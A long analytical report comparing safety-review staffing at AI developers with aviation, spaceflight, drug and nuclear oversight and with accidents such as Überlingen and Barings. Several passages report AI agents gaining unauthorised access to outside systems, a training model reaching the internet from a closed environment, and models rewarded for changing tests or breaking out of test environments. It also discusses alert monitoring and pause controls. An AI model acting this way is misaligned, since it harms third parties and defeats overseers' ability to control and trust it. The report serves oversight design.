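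The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey, in which 39 per cent of the FAA's representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing therefore had evidence of the problem two years before the first crash, though the survey does not establish that pressure kept the four silent about the simulator test. The representatives had the skill and access a good reviewer needs, but their careers depended on the company whose work they were checking.

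The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, so moving every check into the FAA would not have solved the problem by itself. Even in a separate organisation, a manager who wants to stay on good terms with the developer can overrule a reviewer.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA approves each employee who acts for it and assigns its own specialists to advise them. A manufacturer's supervisor who interferes with these employees' work breaks the law and may have to pay a penalty. The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first.

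In 2019 the FAA took over issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft from Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing the job in the others. If Boeing records fewer defects in its weeks than the FAA does in its own, the FAA can investigate whether the aircraft are better or the inspections are weaker. An AI developer could likewise alternate between its own reviewers and an outside assessor on similar tests and compare their findings.

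### NASA after *Columbia*: who pays the safety staff

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's safety organisation relied on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not do its own detailed analyses. Pressure over cost and schedule could therefore influence safety decisions even if nobody intended it.

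The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule. It would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver, which is permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Control over waivers matters as much as the funding, because a programme manager who can grant them can meet all the requirements by dropping the ones the shuttle fails. The board also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the programme's safety staff, and its own resources.

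NASA eventually set up three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health and medical matters. Programmes do not fund them, and a dispute between an authority and a programme manager can go up both chains of command to the NASA administrator. The agency also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers run their own tests and analyses, because safety staff who depend on a programme's calculations can't easily contradict them, even if the staff are funded separately.

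In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety both opposed the launch of the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely, although one safe flight is little evidence that the risk was acceptable. Separate funding had helped the two officials object openly, but it gave them no veto. Griffin had to accept the risk in his own name, which nobody had clearly done for *Columbia*.

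### Drug making: the power to reject a batch

Section 211.22 of the US drug regulations requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit, which can approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. A related rule requires the unit to approve a batch's production records before the batch is released. The unit can reject a batch without having to persuade a production manager, whereas most AI reviewers can only advise.

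The unit also approves or rejects the specifications and procedures that affect a drug's quality. Otherwise, a production department could respond to a failed batch by loosening the limit it failed to meet. The regulation gives the unit access to adequate laboratories and requires its duties to be in writing.

The law makes Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections effective by treating a drug as adulterated if its manufacturer broke the manufacturing rules, even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself. A company therefore can't defend a skipped check by showing that the batch would have passed. AI developers tend to have the opposite incentive, because a release that causes no trouble makes the missing review seem unnecessary.

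The quality unit is still part of the manufacturer, and its decisions depend on the accuracy of its records. In 2013, the US subsidiary of the drug maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. Among other things, it had given false dates for stability tests, which measure how long a drug keeps. It had run some tests weeks or months later than reported, and others within days of one another instead of months apart. A reviewer could have found this by checking the reported dates against the laboratory's original data, but not by reading the reports alone.

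### What an AI developer can borrow

| Field | What the checker can stop | Protection from cost and schedule | Who can still overrule the checker | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Work at a hold point | Reports to a sufficiently independent level of management | Senior management, subject to the NRC | Managers who don't control the project |
| Airline maintenance | An aircraft's return to service | Separate inspection unit | The unit's supervisors, or the manager over both functions | Work that nobody records |
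| Aircraft certification by the manufacturer's staff | Approval of the parts of a design they check | Legal ban on interference | The FAA | The manufacturer sets pay and layoffs |
| Spaceflight | Waivers of technical requirements | Separate funding | The NASA administrator | The head of the agency can accept the risk |
| Drug making | Release of a batch | Separate unit with its own authority | Nobody in production | False records |

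Of these arrangements, only NASA's clearly funds its checkers separately. The others rely more on authority, and in most of them someone senior can still overrule the checker. An AI developer that can't afford a separate department could still adopt much of the rest cheaply. It could list its reviewers by name and subject, set hold points before irreversible steps, and bar product managers from overruling a reviewer.

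Acceptance limits are harder to apply to AI. A nuclear test procedure includes limits taken from the design documents, and a drug maker's quality unit compares each batch with a specification. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities have few settled limits, and experts may disagree about whether a test measures the ability at all. Others may therefore dismiss a reviewer's rejection of a model as a matter of opinion. The reviewer would be in a stronger position if she had to approve the pass mark and the method before the first run, as the drug maker's quality unit does.

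Batch inspection has limited relevance to AI. A drug maker tests each batch because it may differ from the last, but a developer can copy a model exactly and confirm by computer that the copies match. Judging whether the original is safe is harder, and is more like certifying a new aircraft. The Boeing case is therefore the closest parallel to an AI release, since the people who understand the product best mostly work for its maker.

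New AI models also arrive too often, and differ too much, for a developer to assume that old results still hold. The NRC's proposed quality framework, described in ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), would let an owner use the lighter rules only for a repeat of an earlier plant, with no change to its safety equipment. The committee suggested that the NRC reconsider this limit and perhaps admit first-of-a-kind plants. If the proposed limit were applied to AI, a developer could justify a lighter review for a model it had only moved to new computers, but not for one it had trained further.

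Nuclear regulators also have a rule for changes to an existing plant. According to the eCFR, an owner needs the NRC's approval for a change that could cause a new type of accident or would raise the likelihood of a known one more than minimally. The owner also needs approval to depart from the method it used to show the plant was safe. Changing part of that method does not count as a departure if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". An AI developer could adapt this rule by letting evaluators adopt a new scoring method on their own if it made the model look equally or more dangerous, but requiring a reviewer's consent if it made the model look safer. The evaluator who brought her model under the 20 per cent limit by excluding two successful attacks would have needed that consent.

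The rule has a gap, because the owner is the first to judge whether a change needs approval. An AI developer that decides for itself whether a new model is "significantly more capable" has the same discretion. A reviewer could close part of the gap by examining a sample of the changes for which nobody sought approval. According to Nuclear News, however, the NRC has proposed letting owners with an accepted verification programme change some methods without its review.

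A reviewer can be independent without repeating every test. In 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began letting companies reuse test data and analyses from the energy and defence departments' reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the commission promised to keep evaluating each application independently, while some critics feared that classified data would keep outsiders from checking its work. An outside assessor of an AI model can likewise rely on a developer's tests if the developer hands over the transcripts and logs.

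The hardest feature to reproduce inside a company is the regulator's power behind the checks. A nuclear quality manager can warn that the NRC may withhold a licence, and a drug maker's quality unit can warn that the FDA may treat the product as adulterated. California's law requires an AI developer to publish its safety framework, but not to obtain a licence before releasing a model. A reviewer at such a developer can warn that a release would break the company's published promises, so the reviewer's position is stronger if those promises are specific about who may stop a release.

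## How many reviewers and operators are needed

A developer needs enough operators to cover every hour of the week, because someone has to be there in case an alarm goes off, even if they may have nothing to do all night. The number of reviewers depends on how many reports arrive each week, since even a reviewer with the authority to stop a release needs enough time to read the evidence.

### Five people for one seat

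Someone on a 40-hour contract is paid for 2,080 hours a year. If 25 days of holiday, six days of sickness and eight days of training take up 312 of those hours, that person can staff a seat for an average of about 34 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, and 168 divided by 34 is 4.9, so keeping one seat filled at all times takes five people.

Five people supply 170 hours a week, which leaves almost nothing to spare. If each of the week's 21 eight-hour shifts overlaps with the next by 15 minutes for a briefing between operators, covering the seat takes just over 173 hours, and the team has to work overtime or hire a sixth person. If one of the five resigns, each of the other four has to work 42 hours a week, after absences, instead of 34. Requiring two operators at all times doubles the number of people needed to ten.

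The twelve-person team in the earlier example has two monitoring operators, who can cover 68 of the 168 hours in a week, so it should run risky tests only while one of them is at work. This slows a small developer somewhat but has little other downside, because a test can wait until Monday, whereas customers use a released model all weekend.

A cheaper arrangement is to have staff on call, doing other work by day and answering a pager at night. Google's handbook on keeping its services running, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), recommends at least eight engineers if they all work at one site. Two are on call each week, one as a backup, so each engineer is on call one week in four. The handbook also limits each 12-hour shift to two incidents, because each takes about six hours to handle properly and write up.

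If any alert might be urgent, a developer needs five people to make sure that someone is awake when it arrives, even if the alerts would not fill one person's week. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) produced about 1,000 alerts needing human review in five months, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about 46 alerts a week, which would take one person 23 hours a week at half an hour each. Because people on a full rota would spend most of their paid time waiting, managers looking for savings may cut it first.

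### Who answers OpenAI's alarms

No number of operators could have responded in time to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not monitoring the model. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes an even longer delay. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, and the company found out 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity.

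OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. AI models screen the activity and alert people to anything that looks serious. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, high-priority alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes where OpenAI has switched on paging.

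When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI also expects the responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is a good default for a small team because a tired responder who can't work out what happened can stop the run without first proving that something is wrong.

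According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI pages responders at any hour only for alerts from the training of its most advanced models. Alerts from other activity page people only during working hours, and paging is off for employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company says there are too many false alarms to page people around the clock for everything.

Without weekend cover, an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors running, and they raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. That would be ample warning on a Tuesday, but not at the start of a weekend without cover. The replay is also OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of it. Incidents can also happen outside office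 hours, and 11 July was a Saturday.

On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it in about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so the rota had worked. But OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, Mediafax reports, and the company then revised its procedures for intervening. Whatever took the remaining two hours, a second person on watch would have shortened the delay only if that person could have stopped the run without waiting for anyone else.

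OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Deciding to give that order may still take hours, but an automatic pause doesn't have to wait for the decision. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause the affected work, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would do so whenever nobody has dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Automatic pauses let a developer manage with fewer people at night, although some hours of training will be lost to false alarms. They also give whoever runs the training a reason to want alerts dismissed quickly, so someone else should be responsible for dismissing them.

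### Minimum crews and tired operators

Section 50.54(m) of the US reactor licensing regulations has long set a minimum crew for nuclear plants. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, all licensed by the NRC. While the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed operator must be at the controls. By the arithmetic above, filling the four posts on every shift takes 20 people.

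The plant's operating conditions usually allow the crew to be one person short for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, as long as the plant acts at once to find a replacement. An AI developer could be stricter, since it can pause a test much more easily than a utility can shut down a reactor. It might start a high-risk run only when a named operator is on duty, and pause the run if that operator leaves without a replacement.

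Fixed staffing numbers can become outdated as technology changes. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 of them from one control room with three licensed operators, far fewer than under the usual rules. The NRC accepted this in 2021, after NuScale had tested crews on a simulator. A developer that believes three people can do the work of five because software screens its alerts could support that claim in a similar way, by staging unannounced incidents at night and timing the response.

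A minimum crew size helps less if the crew is exhausted. Part 26 of the NRC's rules limits operators and certain other plant workers to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. They normally get at least ten hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. Plants must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average working week to 54 hours or less over periods of up to six weeks.

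Under these limits, four people can cover one seat around the clock by working an average of 42 hours a week each, if none of them is ever away. Three people would need to work 56 hours each, which exceeds the 54-hour average even with no absences. Telephone calls at home also count as work under Part 26 if they take up more than about 30 minutes of a break. An AI developer that adopted this principle would not let a responder who had spent an hour on an alert at 3 a.m. start judging a report at 9 a.m.

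Managers can waive the limits only to deal with a safety threat or to keep the site secure, not because a project is late. In an AI company, people are most likely to work long hours in the weeks before a release, which is also when the most important reports arrive.

### Eight reports a week

Suppose that two reviewers share the eight evaluation reports that arrive in an average week. Each report takes one working day to review, so the two reviewers can finish ten a week. Evaluators still wait nearly three days on average for an answer, because reports don't arrive evenly. Four may come in on a Thursday and none on the following Monday, so some reports have to wait until Friday even though the reviewers are idle on Monday.

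Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for two reviewers who share one queue:

T = S / (1 − ρ²)

Here T is the average time from a report's arrival to its completion, S is the average time to review one report, and ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. If S is one working day and ρ is 0.8, T is 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8 working days. On average, a report is under review for one day and waits for 1.8.

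The formula assumes that reports arrive at random at a steady average rate, that either reviewer can take any report in order of arrival, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Real reports tend to bunch before a release, which makes the wait longer. If all reviews took about the same time, the wait would be shorter.

| Reports a week | Share of capacity used | Average working days until the review is finished |
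|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 70% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 9 | 90% | 5.3 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 10.3 |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | The queue keeps growing |

Going from eight reports a week to nine nearly doubles the time, and going to nine and a half nearly doubles it again. A team that is close to failing may look efficient to a manager, because both reviewers are busy all day.

If one of the two reviewers leaves, eight reports still arrive each week but the other reviewer finishes only five, so the backlog grows by three a week. If the absence lasts four weeks, 12 extra reports are waiting when the second reviewer returns. Together the two reviewers finish ten reports a week, two more than arrive, so clearing the extra reports takes another six weeks.

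Holidays alone bring this team close to its limit. If the reviewers are away as often as the operators, they work about 85 per cent of their contracted time, so over a year they can finish an average of 8.5 reports a week instead of ten, while eight arrive. A third reviewer would cut the average turnaround from 2.8 working days to about 1.2 when all three are present, and keep it at 2.8 when one is away. The third salary pays for cover during absences, though it may look hard to justify in a week when everyone is in.

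The figures above assume that one reviewer judges each report. If two reviewers have to judge every report separately, eight reports a week need 16 reviews. Each reviewer can do five a week, so the developer needs at least four reviewers. A company with only two could complete ten of the 16 reviews.

In practice the queue may not grow as the formula predicts, because people under pressure work faster. A lone reviewer who has to finish eight reports in a 40-hour week has five hours for each instead of eight. The reviewer keeps up by skipping the reruns of failed attempts and the afternoon spent on transcripts. Nobody would notice this from the length of the queue, so the developer should also track the hours spent on each review.

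### Anthropic's overload in spring 2026

Anthropic has described what happened when its checks fell behind. During reinforcement learning, its models attempt tasks in artificial environments, and a badly built environment may reward cheating. For example, a model could pass a programming task by changing the test instead of fixing the program.

Anthropic had expanded its checks with each generation of models, from a few automated classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. But a person still had to decide whether each flagged problem was real, so better detection would have created more work for reviewers. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

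In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems that included rewarding cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each repaired environment had to be recertified before it could enter another training run.

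A freeze works because it stops new work from arriving. The two hypothetical reviewers normally finish two more reports a week than they receive, so they would need 20 weeks to clear a backlog of 40, but only four weeks if no new reports came in. The freeze also gave the owners time to repair their environments, since they were not building new ones. The owners could do the repairs without compromising the check because the certification came afterwards.

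Anthropic's staff wrongly dismissed warnings, as described earlier, which left some flawed environments in training for too long. Anthropic doesn't say when these mistakes happened or blame them on the workload, so they may have had another cause, such as vague criteria. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help prevent such mistakes but will probably also slow each decision. If so, the team will need more people or fewer warnings.

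There is some evidence that letting such environments through can do real damage. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much less badly. Anthropic suspects, but has not established, that the flaws it failed to catch contributed to its July incidents. The experiment also used only bad environments, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a few bad ones among many good ones.

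In August, human review still limited how quickly environments could go into use. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Some stayed paused after most of the training had resumed, until someone could review them by hand. Anthropic was right to review these environments before using them again. In the spring, it had put environments into use while the reviewers were still catching up. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many people reviewed environments or how many environments they had to review, so outsiders can't calculate how overloaded the reviewers were.

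AI tools are likely to make such overloads more common. If they let evaluators write tests and reports twice as fast, 16 reports a week will reach two reviewers who can finish ten. A developer that gives its builders a faster tool should work out in advance how it will affect the review queue.

### What borrowed staff can do

In the same spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

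These engineers joined the security effort, not as extra reviewers for the training environments. An engineer from elsewhere can be useful within days on this kind of work, which included removing old configurations, blocking outgoing network traffic by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. It is usually clear when such tasks are done.

A good software engineer can rerun a failed attempt or check that the logs are complete, but may need longer to learn how to judge an evaluation, such as whether a score of zero means that the model lacks an ability. Only the experienced reviewers can teach this, and they are already behind. Suppose a newcomer finishes two reports a week in the first month but takes up two days of an experienced reviewer's time each week, in which that reviewer would have finished two reports. The team then gains nothing that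 month. Borrowing people therefore helps with a shortage that will last half a year, but hardly helps with a release due in three weeks.

Borrowed staff may also lack independence. An engineer on loan from the product team will soon return to it, and may be reluctant to delay its launch. It is safer to give them work that someone else checks, such as repairing environments, and to leave the opinions to permanent reviewers.

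Anthropic's pause on new features probably helped as much as the transfers, since it left fewer changes to check. Its use of exit criteria is also worth copying, because if the engineers had been due back on a fixed date, their managers could have just waited for it.

### Shorter tests

Review can also fall short when a developer allows less time for it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. One of the eight had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, and said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

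Both accounts may be true. Automation can repeat in a day what took people a month, if someone already knows what to test for. It helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought of. Testers find those by using the model for weeks and following up on what surprises them. Adding testers can't fully replace those weeks either, because one finding often suggests the next experiment.

OpenAI's position has since changed, at least publicly. In November 2026, it wrote that a model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, and that its new requirements slow down releases. It cited GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back, as a model that needed more time. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. These are better signs than the 2025 reports, but they came after serious incidents, and the pause was for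 repairs rather than longer testing.

The outside assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November give an idea of how much work a thorough examination takes. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. They will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage the models to undermine OpenAI's safeguards. This is 24 person-months of work, or about 104 person-weeks. To finish in one week, Apollo would need more than a hundred people, and they would all have to start without being able to learn from each other's earlier work.

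### Published headcounts

Few of the available figures for safety staff show how many people do each job. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of future, much more capable systems, and that about 16 remained. His estimate covered researchers, not the people who test and approve each release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported more than 100 technical staff, which is large for its field. But they test models from several companies and also do research, so far fewer must work on any one model.

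An outsider judging a developer's capacity would learn more from the number of reports each reviewer handles in a week, the time from a report's arrival to the reviewer's opinion, and the hours when an operator is awake and able to stop a run. They would learn little from even an exact headcount, because thirty people could be plenty for two models a year but too few for one a month.

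## What happened when a reviewer was lost or posts were merged

A team can employ enough people and still be one short when something goes wrong. Accident investigators have reconstructed two such cases in air traffic control second by second, and British banking supervisors have explained how one man holding two posts ruined the merchant bank Barings. Both groups could read rosters, recordings and internal memos of a kind that outsiders seldom see at an AI developer.

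### Überlingen, 2002: a colleague at rest

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, Zurich's night shift was supposed to have two controllers and two assistants. The radar controller gave instructions to aircraft, while the planning controller compared their expected routes with the radar picture and warned the radar controller if two of them would pass too close.

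In practice, one controller went to rest in a lounge when traffic fell, and usually came back in the morning. The lounge was out of earshot, so anyone who needed him had to telephone. No official procedure allowed this arrangement, but managers had known about it for years and tolerated it. It made night shifts more comfortable, and with only two controllers on duty, one could rest only if the other worked alone. On the night of the accident, the second controller left about 20 minutes before the collision.

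The controller who stayed had to do the radar work, the planning and part of the supervisor's job. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus to Friedrichshafen airport, a flight neither controller had known about when the other left. The Airbus was on a different radio frequency, so he had to move to the next workstation whenever he spoke to its crew.

About five minutes before the collision, the Tupolev's crew reported flying at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had just reached the same altitude, 64 nautical miles away, on a path that would cross theirs. For the next three and a half minutes, an ordinary instruction to descend would have kept the two aircraft safely apart. A planning controller would have been comparing the flights' routes and positions during that time, and the BFU thought that one who did this properly could have recognised the conflict. The lone controller was busy trying to telephone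 Friedrichshafen. He told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision, a minute too late to ensure the required distance.

Several other defences failed. Technicians were changing the computer system that night, so the visual warning of converging aircraft was off. They had also disconnected the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup system had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich 11 times without getting through. An audible alarm sounded in the Zurich control room, but nobody heard it. The collision avoidance equipment on the two aircraft gave instructions for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend instead, so both aircraft descended. International rules on such conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly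 contradictory.

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent as the immediate causes. The systemic causes it listed included poor rules for collision avoidance equipment and the practice, tolerated for years, of having one controller work alone at night.

### Washington, 2025: two positions for one controller

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The airport's tower has a local control position for aeroplanes and another position for helicopters. The tower's procedures set hours when a separate controller should normally handle helicopters, but let the supervisor combine the positions after considering traffic, weather and staffing.

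The positions were already combined when the supervisor came on duty that day. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could not establish why, according to its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). In June 2024, the tower had stopped requiring a written reason for combining positions. A staff shortage doesn't seem to be the reason, since KION reports that the NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed and said that staffing levels alone did not cause the crash.

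The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and had thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller. Then a helicopter left his airspace, and he didn't ask. The supervisor could have separated the positions himself, but he had been supervising for more than two hours, and the NTSB thought he had probably become less alert. The tower strictly enforced break rules for controllers, but those rules did not cover supervisors.

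About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller and his assistant were handling seven aeroplanes and five helicopters. A separate helicopter controller would have handled only the helicopters, and could more easily have seen that one was heading for an airliner's path. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate, given the traffic volume. It also concluded that the helicopter's crew "might" then have received a better and earlier warning, but not that the aircraft would have missed each other.

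Merging the positions also gave some of the extra work to the assistant, who was supposed to watch for conflicts. She now had to monitor the helicopters' radio frequency as well as the aeroplanes', and she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when an automatic alert sounded. The NTSB thought she should have left the notes until traffic was lighter.

Many other things also went wrong. The helicopter's crew said they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, although they had not positively identified it. They were also flying above the maximum altitude for their route. When the controller told them to pass behind the airliner, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The airliner's warning equipment did not give instructions to climb or descend at such a low altitude.

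The NTSB treated the merging of tower positions as one of the causes, but not the main one. Its statement of probable cause starts with the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had failed to review it or act on warnings. It also cites the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, then the helicopter crew's failure to do so. The combined positions come later, among "additional causal factors". They created a high workload, which degraded the tower team's performance, and the tower had no process for assessing such risks as they arose. A causal factor is a stronger finding than a "contributing factor", the label the NTSB gave to the airport's unsustainable arrival rate. The NTSB recommended that supervisors record their reason whenever they combine another position with local control.

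### Barings, 1995: a trader who settled his own trades

Banks normally separate traders from the settlement staff, who confirm trades, make payments and keep records. At Barings' futures business in Singapore, Nick Leeson was in charge of both groups. The Board of Banking Supervision, a committee attached to the Bank of England, investigated how this allowed him to bring down the bank and published its report in July 1995.

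Barings sent Leeson to Singapore in 1992 to run settlement, and he soon began trading as well. In the summer of 1994, the bank's internal auditors warned that he could start a transaction and then have his staff record it as he wished. They recommended that he give up several settlement duties, including supervising the staff and signing off the reconciliations of the bank's records against those of others. But they accepted that he would have to keep working in both departments, because the settlement staff lacked experience. Barings had still not separated the posts when it collapsed.

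Leeson hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. An independent head of settlement could have asked which client owned it and compared the money London was sending to Singapore with what real clients owed. The hidden losses were about £23 million at the end of 1993, £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million when the bank failed in February 1995. Three-quarters of the final loss arose in 1995, months after the auditors' warning. Separating the posts in autumn 1994 might have saved the bank, although it would not have prevented the earlier losses.

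Barings lacked other checks besides a separate settlement head. Its London office sent hundreds of millions of pounds to Singapore without matching the payments to clients. Senior managers accepted very large profits from trading that they believed carried little risk. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings with questions about the account, but the bank still did not find the losses.

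At Barings, Leeson deceived his employer, whereas the controllers in the two collisions were trying to do their jobs. More staff in the settlement office wouldn't have helped, because the people there already worked for him and the bank needed someone who could refuse his instructions.

### How one absence leads to an accident

These cases show that losing a person or merging two posts can do harm in several ways, most obviously by dividing attention. The Zurich controller was used to working alone at night and normally coped, but when the Airbus arrived he had two demanding tasks at two workstations. The NTSB cites a study of how quickly expert tower controllers detected abnormal events, in which average times ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. A controller at the slow end of that range would have used up most of the time available at Überlingen. An AI company that merges the posts of operator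 and reviewer may likewise see no problem for months, until an urgent alert arrives while the same person is finishing a report. A quiet trial period is therefore weak evidence that the merger is safe.

A person working alone also has **nobody to notice an error**. When the Zurich controller saw that the Tupolev had started to descend, he considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. A colleague looking at the same screen might have corrected him. The BFU noted that the night shift in general left nobody to catch a mistake or a forgotten step.

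At Barings, the main problem was that managers in London lost their second source of information. They could ask questions, but the records they relied on came from the man whose trades they were checking. An approver at an AI company would be in the same position if the evaluator who wrote the report also kept the logs. Air traffic control in Zurich also lost an outside source, because controllers in Karlsruhe could see the conflict between the aircraft but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone.

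**A shortage can also become routine.** In May 2001, the Überlingen controller had let two other aircraft get too close to each other while working alone. Investigators partly blamed his judgement, but noted that the lack of a second controller had made matters worse. The company gave him a 30-minute debriefing and added a distance scale to its radar screens, but did not put a second controller beside him. On the night of the collision, the scale was missing because of the computer work. In Washington, the change in June 2024 had a similar effect, because supervisors no longer had to give a reason for combining the positions and nobody could later find out whether they had one.

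Finally, an organisation may **withdraw its backup systems at the same time**. The BFU thought that Zurich could have managed without the visual warning if it had compensated, for instance by keeping a second controller in the room. But the people who planned the computer work had not specified which warnings would disappear, and neither controller had read the written instructions. The company had assigned a coordinator and a system manager to the control room that night, but nobody had told the controller that they could help him. The dependence between checks discussed earlier can thus arise when two unrelated events are scheduled for the same time. An AI developer could make the same mistake by updating its monitoring software while the second reviewer is on holiday.

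### Airliners that fly with a smaller crew

Removing a person doesn't always make work less safe. Besides two pilots, many early jet airliners had a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical power, cabin pressure and engines. When manufacturers were developing new airliners for two pilots, the main US pilots' union argued that the planes needed a third crew member. A task force appointed by President Reagan concluded in July 1981 that two pilots could fly the new planes safely and that a third person would not make them safer. Two-pilot crews are now standard on large airliners.

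The task force could draw on years of flights by smaller two-pilot jets. Automation also mattered, because it handled much of the engineer's work in the new cockpits. The pilots took over a few of the remaining tasks, and each could still check the other.

Aircraft makers have since proposed going further on long flights, with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that, with current cockpits, this could not yet be shown to be as safe as two-pilot flying. The pilot at the controls might become ill or fall asleep with nobody there to notice, and the resting pilot would need time to wake up fully before taking over. It is reasonable to expect anyone who wants to remove a check to show that doing so is as safe as keeping it, even though the study did not prove that the proposal was dangerous.

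Only one pilot was at the controls of the Boeing at Überlingen when the first collision warning came, because the copilot had just left for the lavatory. The captain started to respond about two seconds after receiving the instruction to descend. One person was enough for this task because the instruction was clear and no planning was needed. But if the captain had fallen ill, the copilot would have had to discover this before taking over.

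The changes in aviation and at Barings differ in what happened to the missing person's tasks:

| Change | What happened to the tasks | Who could still catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners without a flight engineer | Equipment took over most of them | Two pilots, who check each other |
| One pilot at the controls during the cruise (proposed) | The remaining pilot and the equipment would share them | Nobody in the cockpit while the other pilot rests |
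| Zurich at night | The radar controller also did the planning | Nobody qualified in the control room who was watching the traffic |
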